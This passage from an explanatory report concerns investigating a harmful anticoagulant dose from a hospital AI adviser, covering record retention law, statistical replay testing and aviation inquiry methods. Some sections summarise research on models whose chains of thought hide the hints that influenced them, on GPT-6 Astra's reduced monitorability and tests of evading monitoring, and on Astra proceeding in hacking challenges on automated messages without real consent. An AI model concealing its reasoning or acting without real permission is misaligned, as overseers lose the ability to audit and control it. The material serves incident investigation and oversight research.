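The provider must also investigate, but until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes. An administrator would rightly want the superseded guideline, version 3, out of the document store within minutes, because other patients are at risk. The safe order is to copy the store and its search index, block version 3 from retrieval, and record who took each step and when. Nobody should delete version 3 until the authorities know about the incident.

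For medical devices, Article 73 as adopted in 2024 covers only breaches of fundamental-rights law, because EU device law already has its own incident reporting. An overdose would therefore normally be reported to the device authorities, while an adviser that systematically gave worse recommendations to one ethnic group might have to be reported under the AI Act.

### Guidance and standards

The European Commission published draft guidance on Article 73, with a reporting template, in September 2025. AI Investigations still listed it as a draft in June 2026 and noted that it explains what to report, to whom and by when, but not how to conduct the investigation the Act requires.

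Technical standards are supposed to fill in the detail of Article 12. The international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, sets out common capabilities, requirements and an information model for event logging in AI systems. In June 2026, ISO's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* listed it as "under publication", with up to seven weeks of production work left. In early September, StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* still listed it as a final draft. A deployer should check its status before citing it in a contract.

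Europe is also writing its own standard, EN 18229-1. In May, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC sent out a draft of the part on logging, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), for comment. VDE's *A look into draft standards for AI system logging* lists what the draft covers, including how to choose which events to log through risk management, what deployers need for monitoring, and what to put in the instructions for use. The draft refers to ISO/IEC 24970 for support. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) noted in June that neither standard was final. Because events are chosen through risk management, two hospitals could follow the same method and keep different records.

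### Two American rules

American law already has a much stricter rule for some firms. Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires securities brokers and dealers to keep many business communications for at least three years, the first two in an easily accessible place. Firms must keep electronic records either in a form that nobody can rewrite or erase, or in a system with a complete, time-stamped audit trail of every change and deletion, from which they can recreate the original. The AI Act's logging articles are much vaguer about how records must be protected.

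It is less clear whether an AI adviser's reply to a broker counts as a business communication, because the SEC wrote the rule for messages between people. If the broker pastes the reply into an email to a client, the rule plainly covers the email. But it may not cover the context window the adviser used to generate the reply, which could be the only place where an investigator could see why the adviser recommended that investment.

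The rule for health records is looser. The security rule of HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, requires organisations that hold electronic patient data to have mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in the systems that contain or use it, but does not list the events to record. It sets a six-year retention period for required documentation, but does not make clear whether this covers the raw logs. Organisations usually keep these logs to show who looked at a patient's file. The logs would show that clinician 2281 opened the patient's record at 14:01, but not what the adviser recommended a minute later.

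### What these laws leave open

None of the EU or US rules expressly requires the hospital to keep the context window, the retrieved passages, the text on the screen or the clinician's response. The AI Act and HIPAA do not require a hospital to use hash chains or to have an outside party hold the hashes, so a hospital could comply even if its own administrators can rewrite the log. The rules also do not require a provider to keep a retired model available for an investigator to test.

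The injured person is also in a weak position to obtain the records. Under Article 73, the incident report goes to an authority, not to the family. The Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on high-risk systems, but that right covers only the listed uses, not medical devices, and does not include access to the log.

Rules for vehicle recorders are far more specific about which data to store, and courts have their own ways of treating computer evidence, but neither was designed for language-model advice. A deployer that wants to investigate incidents has to go beyond the legal minimum, and privacy law limits how far it can go.

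### Data protection

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows organisations to hold only the personal data they need for a stated purpose, and only for as long as they need it. People can also ask organisations to erase their data in certain circumstances. Health data has extra protection.

Organisations can still keep advice records under these rules. They can refuse to erase data that they need to meet a legal duty or to bring or defend a legal claim. Those grounds easily justify keeping a full record of a dangerous prescription until the period for claims ends, but it is much harder to justify keeping the same detail about a request to reword an appointment letter.

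The GDPR can also help the injured person, since Article 15 entitles people to a copy of their personal data. In *FT v DW*, a case from Germany, a patient wanted his dental records because he suspected mistakes in his treatment. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that he was entitled to a first copy free of charge, whatever his reason for asking. An advice record about a named patient contains much of that patient's data, so Article 15 may give the patient more direct access to the evidence than anything in the AI Act. The hospital could still withhold information about other people, and the patient gets nothing if the hospital never stored the record.

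### The New York Times preservation order

A court can override a provider's deletion schedule. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that the company had infringed copyright by training its models on the newspaper's articles. The newspaper and other publishers wanted chat logs as evidence of what ChatGPT had produced. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had deleted.

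According to OpenAI, the order affected ordinary ChatGPT accounts and API customers without zero retention, but not ChatGPT Enterprise. A hospital on standard API terms could therefore have had patients' details held for months because of a copyright dispute it had no part in.

OpenAI's general duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement the court approved in October. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside and continue preserving logs from certain accounts the publishers had identified. In November, Judge Wang ordered it to hand over 20 million chats after removing identifying details. OpenAI objected that almost all of them were irrelevant to the case, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026.

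The order supports both sides of the argument about retention. The publishers needed evidence that OpenAI's routine deletion would have destroyed. But millions of people had written those chats without expecting lawyers to see them, and removing names does not always hide who wrote a long, personal message.

### How much to keep

The strongest objection to keeping everything is that a breach would expose more records. At 2,000 consultations a day, a hospital holds about 60,000 advice records at any time if it deletes them after 30 days, and about 2.2 million if it keeps them for three years. Typed questions may also contain details that nobody would have entered in a formal medical record.

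People may also become less candid, which could make the conversations themselves worse. A junior doctor might not ask a basic question if it will stay on file for years, and a patient might leave something out if a chatbot is taking notes.

Lawyers also worry about large stores of records, because opponents in a lawsuit can demand whatever exists, which may include embarrassing material that has little to do with the harm. Wityak has seen organisations hurt their standing with regulators and insurers by documenting that they needed a control and then failing to introduce it. She advises them to record why they postponed the work, what protects them meanwhile and when they will revisit it. That seems right for advice records too. A hospital with no record of a harmful dose is also exposed, because it cannot show that its staff acted reasonably.

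These objections count against keeping every record for the same length of time. They are much weaker against tiered retention, in which the hospital sets how long to keep each record according to the risk of the advice. The periods below are only a starting point.

| Record | How long to keep it |
|---|---|
| Rewording letters and similar tasks | Full text for 30 days, then only the time, user and software versions |
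| Dosing and other high-risk advice | Full record until the period for legal claims ends |
| System prompts, guideline versions, approvals and tests | As long as any advice record that depends on them |
| Anything under an incident hold | Until the review and any legal case have ended |

The third row matters because deleting a file that costs little to keep can make a more expensive record useless. If the hospital keeps the anticoagulant record for three years but deletes version 4 of the guideline after one year, an investigator can no longer show that the advice was out of date. System prompts and guidelines rarely contain personal data, so there is little reason to delete them early.

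The encryption that lets the hospital erase records also reduces the damage from a breach, provided that a records office holds the keys and the recorder's administrators hold only the encrypted text. OpenAI is developing a similar option, in which it stores the content but only the customer has the keys. This prevents a provider's staff from browsing the records, but a court could still order the hospital to decrypt them, so it only partly addresses the fear of lawsuits.

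An incident hold suspends deletion of particular records once somebody reports harm or a near miss. In the United States, the duty to preserve evidence usually begins when an organisation can reasonably expect a lawsuit, and a court can penalise an organisation that lets routine deletion continue after that. The hold should cover related cases, which here means the records of every patient for whom version 3 of the guideline was in the context window, along with the relevant system prompts, index copies and laboratory logs. It need not cover every consultation the hospital held that month. A named person should approve the hold, notify the provider the same day, and review it every few months so that it doesn't become permanent by neglect.

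A hold cannot save a record that the hospital has already deleted, so the ordinary retention period has to be longer than the time harm takes to appear. A bleed from too much anticoagulant may appear within days. But if an adviser wrongly reassures a clinician about a shadow on a scan, nobody may notice the error for two years, long after a log kept for 30 days has been deleted.

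## Finding out why the adviser said it: replay and the model's stated reasons

A good record sometimes explains an answer by itself. On 12 March, the model received only version 3 of the dosing guideline and recommended the version 3 dose. But suppose the hospital's outpatient clinic runs a second installation of the adviser, with room for three passages instead of two. A week earlier, that installation received both versions of the guideline for a patient whose creatinine clearance was 44 ml/min. Version 4 specified 15 mg, but the adviser recommended 20 mg. The record contains the model's full input and output but doesn't explain why the model gave the old dose.

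An investigator can run the adviser again on the recorded inputs, or read whatever reasons the model wrote down. Replay gives better evidence, but only if the investigator treats it as a statistical test.

### Why the same input gives different answers

Some of the variation is deliberate. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random. The temperature setting controls how strongly the draw favours the likelier tokens. Suppose that where the clinic's answer states the dose, the model assigns 63% to "15" and 37% to "20". At temperature 1, the software would choose "20" in 37% of runs. At 0.2, the clinic's setting, the software raises both probabilities to the fifth power and rescales them to add up to 100%, which reduces "20" to about 7%. At temperature zero, it always takes the likelier token, so an investigator who chose that setting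 to get a cleaner test would see 15 mg in every run and never the dangerous 20 mg.

Even at temperature zero, real systems do not always give the same answer to the same prompt. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* described an experiment with Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a large model whose weights anyone can download. The lab sent it the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

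The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change the total. The sum (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 comes out as 0, because 0.1 is too small to register beside 10^20, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) comes out as 0.1. A busy server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the chips, split up their sums differently for batches of different sizes. The clinic's answer can therefore depend on how many other people were using the provider's server at that moment, and the hospital has no way to log that number.

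Rounding changes the choice of token only when two candidates have nearly equal probabilities, so it would not change the choice in a 63 to 37 split. A one-line dose recommendation has few near-ties, but a model that writes thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers will meet many more. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a NeurIPS 2025 paper, found that small rounding differences in early tokens can lead such a model to a different chain of thought and affect its accuracy. The number and version of the chips also affected the results.

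A replay may also give a different answer because the provider routes requests between several models or configurations, or has updated the model since the incident. The hospital can't control either of these. Its own documents may also have changed, but an investigator can avoid that problem by sending the stored context window instead of repeating the search.

### Exact repetition

Thinking Machines Lab fixed the batching problem with kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. The lab timed the fix on a smaller model, Qwen-3-8B, running on one graphics chip. Generating 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved version.

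Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported that deterministic mode slowed SGLang, a program that serves models to users, by 34.35% on average. In this mode, SGLang also accepts a seed for each request, so it can repeat a run exactly at temperatures above zero. The clinic would need these seeds because its temperature is set to 0.2.

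Researchers spent much of 2026 trying to reduce the slowdown further. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a server's total output fell by 56% when one request that needed repeatable output was added to ten that did not, because the whole batch had to use the slower kernels. The paper suggests that this may be why operators mostly keep such modes for debugging and verification. Its method generates text quickly, checks it and redoes whatever fails the check. *CoRun* (2026) measured losses of up to 74% with the slower kernels and avoids most of that loss by padding batches to a fixed shape. *BlockLock* (2026) fixes the batch size for each deployment.

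In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) report the smallest slowdown. They fix only the few batch-dependent values that decide which kernel runs, and report 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time per output token, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for existing repeatable modes. They tested their own software on two models with downloadable weights, so the figures are weak evidence about large commercial services. *BlockLock* states that current serving systems do not provide reproducibility in practice.

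*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) examines which parts of a system need to be repeatable to meet a given governance requirement, and how much overhead this adds. A hospital that runs its own model and handles 2,000 consultations a day could tolerate repeatable arithmetic even if it doubled the response time, and would gain a way to authenticate its records. If an outside expert loads the same weights and software on the same type of chip, enters the recorded input and seed, and gets the recorded answer word for word, the record is very probably genuine. But this replay cannot show how often the adviser makes a mistake, because the same seed produces the same answer every time.

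### Model version attestation

Before relying on a replay, the investigator needs to know that the model under test is the one that gave the advice. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call the proof of this "model version attestation". They define it as a verifiable, timestamped link between an observed behaviour and the model version, configuration, retrieval state and serving context that produced it. Without it, an outside investigator has to assume the model is the same and usually can't check.

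Dehghantanha and Homayoun list attestation among the capabilities that investigators still lack, and note that the AI Act does not define it. Commercial providers offer parts of it. A response usually comes with a model name and an identifier, but the name is the provider's own claim and does not cover the serving configuration. The OpenAI and Anthropic retention and retirement terms described in the previous section help preserve evidence but do not prove which model ran.

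A hospital that runs downloaded weights can collect some evidence on its own of which model gave the advice. It can log a hash of the weights file with each advice record, along with the software version and settings, and include these entries in the root hash it sends for timestamping every hour. These records still don't prove that the server loaded the file whose hash it logged.

A hospital that depends on a provider can at least check for unannounced changes. Every day, its software can send the adviser the same set of questions, several times each, and compare the spread of answers with that of previous weeks. A sudden shift would suggest that the provider had changed something and would date the change to within a day.

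### Replay as a statistical test

Reproducing a failure is an old way to find its cause. Hospital staff used it to expose a fault in the Therac-25, a 1980s radiation-therapy machine. An AI adviser may fail in only a small share of runs, so the investigator has to replay the case many times and count the failures.

For the clinic's case, the investigator sends the stored context window to the same model 200 times with the original settings and keeps every answer. The search and the laboratory query stay switched off because both would return today's data. Before the first run, the investigator decides what counts as harmful, in this case any dose above 15 mg. It also helps to spread the runs over several hours, so that the server's load varies, and to make sure that the software does not return cached answers.

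In this invented example, 14 of the 200 replays recommend 20 mg, which is 7%. Another 200 runs would probably give a slightly different figure. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.07 and n = 200, the interval runs from about 4.2% to 11.4%. The simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), works badly for rare events. With one harmful answer in 200 runs, its lower limit is below zero.

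A provider that tries the question once and reports that it could not reproduce the error may be telling the truth, but it has learned almost nothing about how often the error occurs. If the true rate of harmful answers is 7%, a single run will give the safe dose 93% of the time, and ten runs in a row will all give it 48% of the time. The investigator needs 42 runs to reduce the chance of missing the problem to 5%. After one run with no harmful answer, the 95% Wilson interval for the harmful rate is 0 to 79%. Even after 200 clean runs, the upper limit is 1.9%.

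A rate of 7% also does not make the error acceptable, because clinicians who asked the same question about 100 similar patients would receive the dangerous recommendation about seven times.

The same test on the record of 12 March should give a very different result. That context window contained only version 3, so nearly every replay should recommend 20 mg. If only a few did, the investigator would have to check whether the provider had changed the model or whether the record was incomplete.

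### Removing the superseded guideline

To find out whether version 3 mattered in the clinic's case, the investigator deletes that passage from the context window, leaves the rest unchanged and runs another 200 replays. The adviser recommends 20 mg in only one of them, or 0.5%, with an interval of about 0.1% to 2.8%. This interval does not overlap with the earlier one.

A rough calculation suggests this is unlikely to be luck. The two sets contain 15 harmful answers between them. If the passage made no difference, each would be equally likely to fall in either set, like a coin toss. In 15 tosses, at least 14 land the same way about once in a thousand attempts.

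The investigator can therefore report that, under these conditions, the superseded passage raised the rate of harmful recommendations from around 0.5% to around 7%. So the recommendation the patient received very probably depended on the passage, but this isn't certain because the model occasionally recommends 20 mg without it.

Deleting a passage also shortens the context and moves the remaining text, and either change could affect the answer. The investigator can instead replace the passage with an unrelated one of the same length, and can also leave version 3 in place and change only its dose from 20 to 15. If the harmful answers disappear in both tests, the dose in version 3 very likely caused them.

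Other edits may work as well as the deletion. Suppose that adding an instruction to the system prompt to follow the latest version of any guideline also brings the rate close to zero. Then the lack of that instruction was also a cause. Replay cannot divide the blame between the person who wrote the system prompt and the person who should have withdrawn version 3. It also can't explain why the hospital had no working procedure for withdrawing guidelines, which may be the most important finding of the review.

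*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) automated this kind of test. The software samples 30 responses to each prompt, and an AI model looks through them for unexpected behaviour. An AI agent then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 different ways, samples again each time and measures how much the behaviour changes. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of numbers that a short piece of code would produce in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the code's two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30, which indicates that the original names had misled the model.

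In another of their cases, closer to what a deployer might face, a model invented a file name for a tool call. The system prompt contained a rule to respond with "NO other text". When the agent removed that rule, the model reported that the file was missing. Investigators who looked only at the invented name would have blamed the model and left the rule in place.

A whole investigation cost Karvonen and colleagues about $1 to $2. At the $5 per million input tokens they paid, the hospital could replay a 4,000-token context window 200 times for $4, plus a little for the output. But the hospital can't copy their design, because they were looking for large effects. They counted an edit as changing the behaviour only if it moved the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no real effect if it moved the rate by 15 or less. By that standard, the fall from 7% to 0.5% would count as no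 real effect. With only 30 replays at the 7% rate, there would also be an 11% chance of seeing no harmful answers.

Trying many edits also raises the risk of a false positive. If an investigator tests 15 edits that do nothing, and accepts any result that chance would produce one time in 20, there is a 54% chance that at least one will seem to matter. The investigator should repeat the most promising edit with fresh runs before reporting it. Karvonen and colleagues use a separate judge to review the experiments, but they still treat the written explanations as probably incomplete or partly wrong and rely only on the measured outcomes.

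If the provider has retired the model, none of these tests is possible. The hospital can send the same context window to a successor, but if the successor does not recommend 20 mg, the old model could still have been at fault. If the successor does recommend 20 mg, this suggests that the context window could mislead more than one model, which is useful but indirect evidence. A missing temperature setting is a less serious problem, but replays at the provider's default temperature give the rate for that temperature, not for 0.2. The hospital should therefore run its replays in the first days after an incident, while the same model is still available, and store the results with the advice record.

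### Reasons the model writes

An investigator may also have text that looks like an explanation. It could be the chain of thought the model generated before its answer, the provider's summary of that chain of thought, or the model's reply when someone later asked why it had recommended 20 mg. The investigator should record in the case file which of these each text is, because they deserve different amounts of trust.

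An explanation the model gives when questioned later deserves the least trust. The model generates it from the text of the conversation and has no record of the computation that produced the earlier answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from earlier research, in which researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model reached the correct answer by combining an approximate sum, something near 36 plus something near 60, with other features that did more exact arithmetic. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one, which was not what it had done.

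Suppose a clinician asks the adviser why it recommended 20 mg, and it cites reduced kidney function. That reply is a plausible justification, but it isn't evidence of why the adviser gave the first answer, and it may come from a newer version of the model. It still belongs in the record because the clinician may have acted on it.

A chain of thought is better evidence, because the model generates it before the answer and it can influence that answer, though it may omit other influences. A summary of the chain of thought can lose more information. If the full text contains the sentence "version 4 lowers this, but version 3 is the first document listed", and the summary records only that the model compared the guidelines, the investigator loses the best lead in the case.

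### The hint experiments

A chain of thought is faithful if it correctly describes the factors that led to the answer. Researchers can't observe those factors directly, so many deliberately introduce one. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) is the best-known study of this kind. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes its design and repeats the experiment with other models.

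Anthropic's researchers took multiple-choice questions from the standard tests MMLU and GPQA and added six types of hint that pointed to a particular answer. One type appealed to the opinion of an authority, and another presented the answer as improperly obtained information. If the model changed its answer to match the hint, the researchers checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned it in 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. The chains of thought that left it out were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so length was not a sign of honesty. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, their chains of thought mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

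Those models are now old, and newer ones vary widely. Young tested 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights on 498 questions, using the same six types of hint. The share of influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method and model family predicted this rate better than model size did. The rate also depends on the classification method. Young reports that three automatic methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall figures up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

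Hint tests may also overstate unfaithfulness, according to other researchers cited by Barez and colleagues. Barez and colleagues' own definition of faithfulness requires a chain of thought to include the causes that mattered, but not every step of the computation. They still conclude that nobody should treat a chain of thought as a sufficient explanation without further checks. In a sample of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought, they found that 21.7% relied on the text as an account of how the model worked, including 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI. These figures are approximate because they had another language model classify the papers from excerpts.

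Unlike a planted hint, a retrieved guideline is something the adviser is supposed to use, but a model can fail to mention legitimate influences too. Young cites a test in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If the chain of thought from the clinic's adviser never mentions version 3, the document may still have influenced the advice, and the investigator should still run the removal test.

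The reasoning text can also look sensible while the model departs from its instructions. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) reports tests in which models were supposed to stay faithful to a source document. On what the paper calls opposing sources, Claude Sonnet argued in 65.1% of its reasoning texts that the source was misinformation, and then departed from it. GPT-4o's most common failure was to discuss the document's structure and then depart from it without comment. The paper warns that Claude's reasoning looks responsible to a reader who does not have the original instruction. At the hospital, a paragraph about patient safety might read well on its own, but an investigator who compared it with the system prompt instruction "use only the retrieved guideline" would see where the model stopped following the guideline.

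### GPT-6 Astra and monitorability

Researchers increasingly study monitorability, a more modest standard than faithfulness. It is the extent to which a reader, usually another AI model, can work out from the text how the model behaved. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) says that a chain of thought may be useful evidence even if it does not faithfully explain the answer. Some tests change the input and check whether the reader can detect that the change influenced the model. Others check whether the reader can identify how the model solved a problem, or whether it cheated on a task.

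OpenAI used tests of this kind on GPT-6 Astra, which it released on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that the results show a need for auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought. This admission is notable because OpenAI itself uses chains of thought to monitor its models.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes most of the decrease to shorter chains of thought, some of them empty or nearly so, which often left out the evidence a reader needed. When the model wrote at greater length, most of the gap closed, but it remained on a set of health questions called "Patient Opinion". There, the researchers' change to the input shifted the model's answers, but in its reasoning the model justified them on grounds that looked independent of the change. In its final answers, it cited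 the influence more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, so an investigator should read the answer as well as the reasoning.

Astra is also much better at following instructions about what its reasoning should look like. Among chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, it followed such instructions in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. In one case, Astra was told to think about anything except the question. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly, but its reasoning text contained nothing about how it found the answer.

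OpenAI got its most worrying results by telling Astra to evade monitoring, and it found no sign that the model could conceal reasoning it needed inside ordinary-looking text. These results therefore do not show that Astra routinely hides its reasons from hospitals. Short and empty chains of thought are a more practical problem for investigators. If an adviser answers routine dosing questions with almost no written reasoning, a hospital that planned to rely on that reasoning will have little to review. The hospital could ask for longer reasoning on high-risk questions, but the answers would be slower.

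### Why keep the text at all

An investigator can still use a chain of thought to decide what to test first. If the clinic's text includes the statement that version 3 sets the dose at 20 mg above 30 ml/min, the investigator can run 400 replays to test whether that passage affected the advice. Without that statement, the investigator might have to try many edits to find the passage that mattered. Replay costs a few dollars, so even an unreliable lead is worth testing.

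A model's reasoning text sometimes shows plainly what it was doing. OpenAI's system card summarises tests in which the UK government's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking challenges. Astra often asked for permission before certain actions but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages. In some of these cases, its raw chain of thought described the messages as automated. An investigator who saw only the actions might have concluded that the model mistook an automated message for a person's consent. The research groups METR and Redwood also used raw chains of thought when they investigated the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

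The full text is also more useful than the answer shown to the user. In a companion study, *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) took 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading hint and searched them for words related to that hint.

| Where hint-related words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

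Someone who read only the answers would have missed the hint in about two-thirds of these cases. Models differed widely. None of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 answers contained a relevant word, although 93.0% of its reasoning texts did. Young's method is crude. For example, it counted the word "source" as a mention of one type of hint, but a model can use that word for other reasons, so the true share of acknowledgments in the reasoning may be lower.

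Young studied models whose full reasoning was available. Hospitals can often read only the summaries that commercial providers supply, which Young did not test.

### Looking inside the model

An investigator who has the model's weights has more options, the simplest of which is to read the probabilities directly. If the model states the dose without reasoning first, its probabilities for "15" and "20" at that point make hundreds of replays unnecessary. If it reasons first, those probabilities depend on the reasoning, which can vary between runs, so the investigator still has to run replays.

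Interpretability research tries to identify the internal computations that produced an output. It can expose a false explanation, as it did with the sum of 36 and 59. Barez and colleagues describe another case, in which researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a derivation that ended in 4, but its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the hint and chosen an intermediate value of 0.8 to fit. An investigator who read only the derivation would have thought the model had calculated the answer.

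Such findings come from close study of single examples, and general-purpose tools have done less well. Karvonen and colleagues asked an AI agent to predict from a transcript whether a particular edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. They then gave the agent three tools that describe a model's internal activity. None improved its predictions, although all three had helped in earlier exercises where researchers had trained a hidden behaviour into a model. The tools often picked up both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but one tool's output identified that part of the prompt as the cause for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect. Karvonen and colleagues did not test methods that alter the model's internal activity, which might do better. They also point out that anyone with access to the model can make the edit and see what happens.

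Training-data attribution tries to identify the training examples that made an output more likely. Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat this method, comparing weights and inspecting internal activity as sources of indicators, not proof of cause. In large models these methods are often approximate, depend on assumptions and are hard for others to reproduce.

In the clinic's case, attribution might help explain the one replay in 200 that still recommended 20 mg after the investigator had removed version 3. The answer may have come from old guidelines or articles in the training data that quote the former dose. The provider could search for such documents and leave them out of the training data for a planned test model to see whether the rate falls. The hospital can't do this itself. It would also need about 600 replays to have a 95% chance of seeing a harmful answer this rare at least once.

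## Reviews of people who followed or rejected automated advice: aviation, the military and medicine

Replay can show how often an adviser recommends 20 mg, but not why a clinician then ordered it. Investigators in aviation, the military and radiotherapy had to explain such decisions long before language models existed. In their cases, people overruled a correct instruction from a machine, misread correct data, or relied on a machine that was dangerously wrong. How much the investigators could establish depended on what the equipment had recorded, who ran the inquiry, and whether witnesses could safely be frank.

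### How aviation investigates

The rules for investigating air accidents are in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, published the first edition in 1951 and the thirteenth as *Annex 13* (2024). The annex's central rule, quoted in SKYbrary's *ICAO Laws and Regulations* (2022), is that the "sole objective" of an investigation is to prevent accidents and incidents, not to apportion blame or liability. Police and courts can still pursue blame and liability in separate proceedings.

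The state where the accident happened usually leads the investigation. It must have an independent authority that can "withstand political or other interference or pressure" (ICAO Annex 13, quoted in AIN's *Aviation Heeds Lessons from ICAO Annex 13*, 2023). The authority has to be independent of the airline. It should also be independent of the aviation regulator, because the regulator approved the aircraft, the training and the procedures, any of which may have contributed to the accident.

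Independent investigators still need help from people who know the equipment. The states that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft can each appoint a representative, who may bring advisers from the airline or manufacturer. A state whose citizens died can send an expert. According to Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*, that expert may visit the scene, see the factual information that the lead state releases, and receive the final report. None of these people controls the findings. If a state disagrees with the draft, the investigating authority must either amend the report or attach the state's comments.

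Large airliners carry two recorders in crash-resistant cases. The flight data recorder stores measurements such as altitude, heading and the position of the controls. The cockpit voice recorder stores what the crew say and other cockpit sounds, including spoken warnings from the aircraft's systems. Together, the recordings show the machine's advice, the crew's discussion of it and the crew's action on a single timeline.

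Annex 13 restricts the use of voice recordings, witness statements and similar records for anything other than the investigation, because few people would welcome a microphone at work if their employer or a prosecutor could freely use the recording. A state's designated authority can still release a record if it decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to the current investigation and later ones. After a series of meetings between 2008 and 2010, ICAO set up a task force on protecting safety information, which recommended changes to three of the treaty's annexes.

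Protected testimony is part of "just culture" in aviation. Under EU aviation law, this means that front-line staff are not punished for actions, omissions or decisions in keeping with their experience and training, but can still be punished for gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts. Much depends on who decides whether an act is punishable, and in many countries that is a prosecutor who has no duty to consider future investigations.

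### The Überlingen collision

Most airliners carry a traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS), which works independently of controllers on the ground. It first alerts the crew to nearby traffic. If a collision threatens, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend at a stated rate. The systems on the two aircraft coordinate their advisories, so if one crew hears "climb", the other hears "descend".

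On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner carrying 69 people and a Boeing cargo aircraft carrying two pilots were flying at about 36,000 feet over southern Germany, on paths that crossed at right angles. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Investigation (BFU), reconstructs, second by second, the last minute before they collided.

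| Time (UTC) | Event | Main record |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic | Voice recorders |
| 21:34:49 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend | Radio recording |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS instructs the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb; the Tupolev's pilot is already starting to descend | Voice and data recorders, TCAS data |
| 21:34:59 | The Tupolev's copilot points out the "climb" instruction; the instructor replies that the controller is guiding them down | Voice recorder |
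| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend | Radio recording |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew report a "TCAS descent" to Zurich | Radio recording |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb faster | Voice recorder |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet | Data recorders, radar |

The Boeing's crew followed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. They collided, and all 71 people aboard died. The Tupolev crew's choice was a detrimental override, which means rejecting correct advice.

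Three of the four recorders were badly damaged, but the BFU's laboratory had read all of them by the fifth day. The crash destroyed the Boeing's TCAS computer, while the Tupolev's still held essential data about both aircraft. Russian specialists helped the German investigators identify the crew members' voices and translate their words. A Russian speaker from another German agency then checked the transcript, and everyone involved approved it. The BFU remained responsible for the conclusions it drew from the transcript.

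Even this record did not show why the Tupolev's pilot pulled back on the control column six seconds after the "climb" instruction. The data recorder captured only the movement, which would normally raise the nose. He might have been starting to obey TCAS, or reacting to the copilot's remark. The BFU reasonably inferred that he was only adjusting a descent that had begun abruptly, since the aircraft continued down at about 1,200 feet per minute.

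Specialists at Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, ran three simulations of the encounter, using three sources of recorded data and two analysis tools. The simulations confirmed that TCAS had worked as designed on both aircraft, and that its first instructions would have kept the planes safely apart if both crews had followed them accurately.

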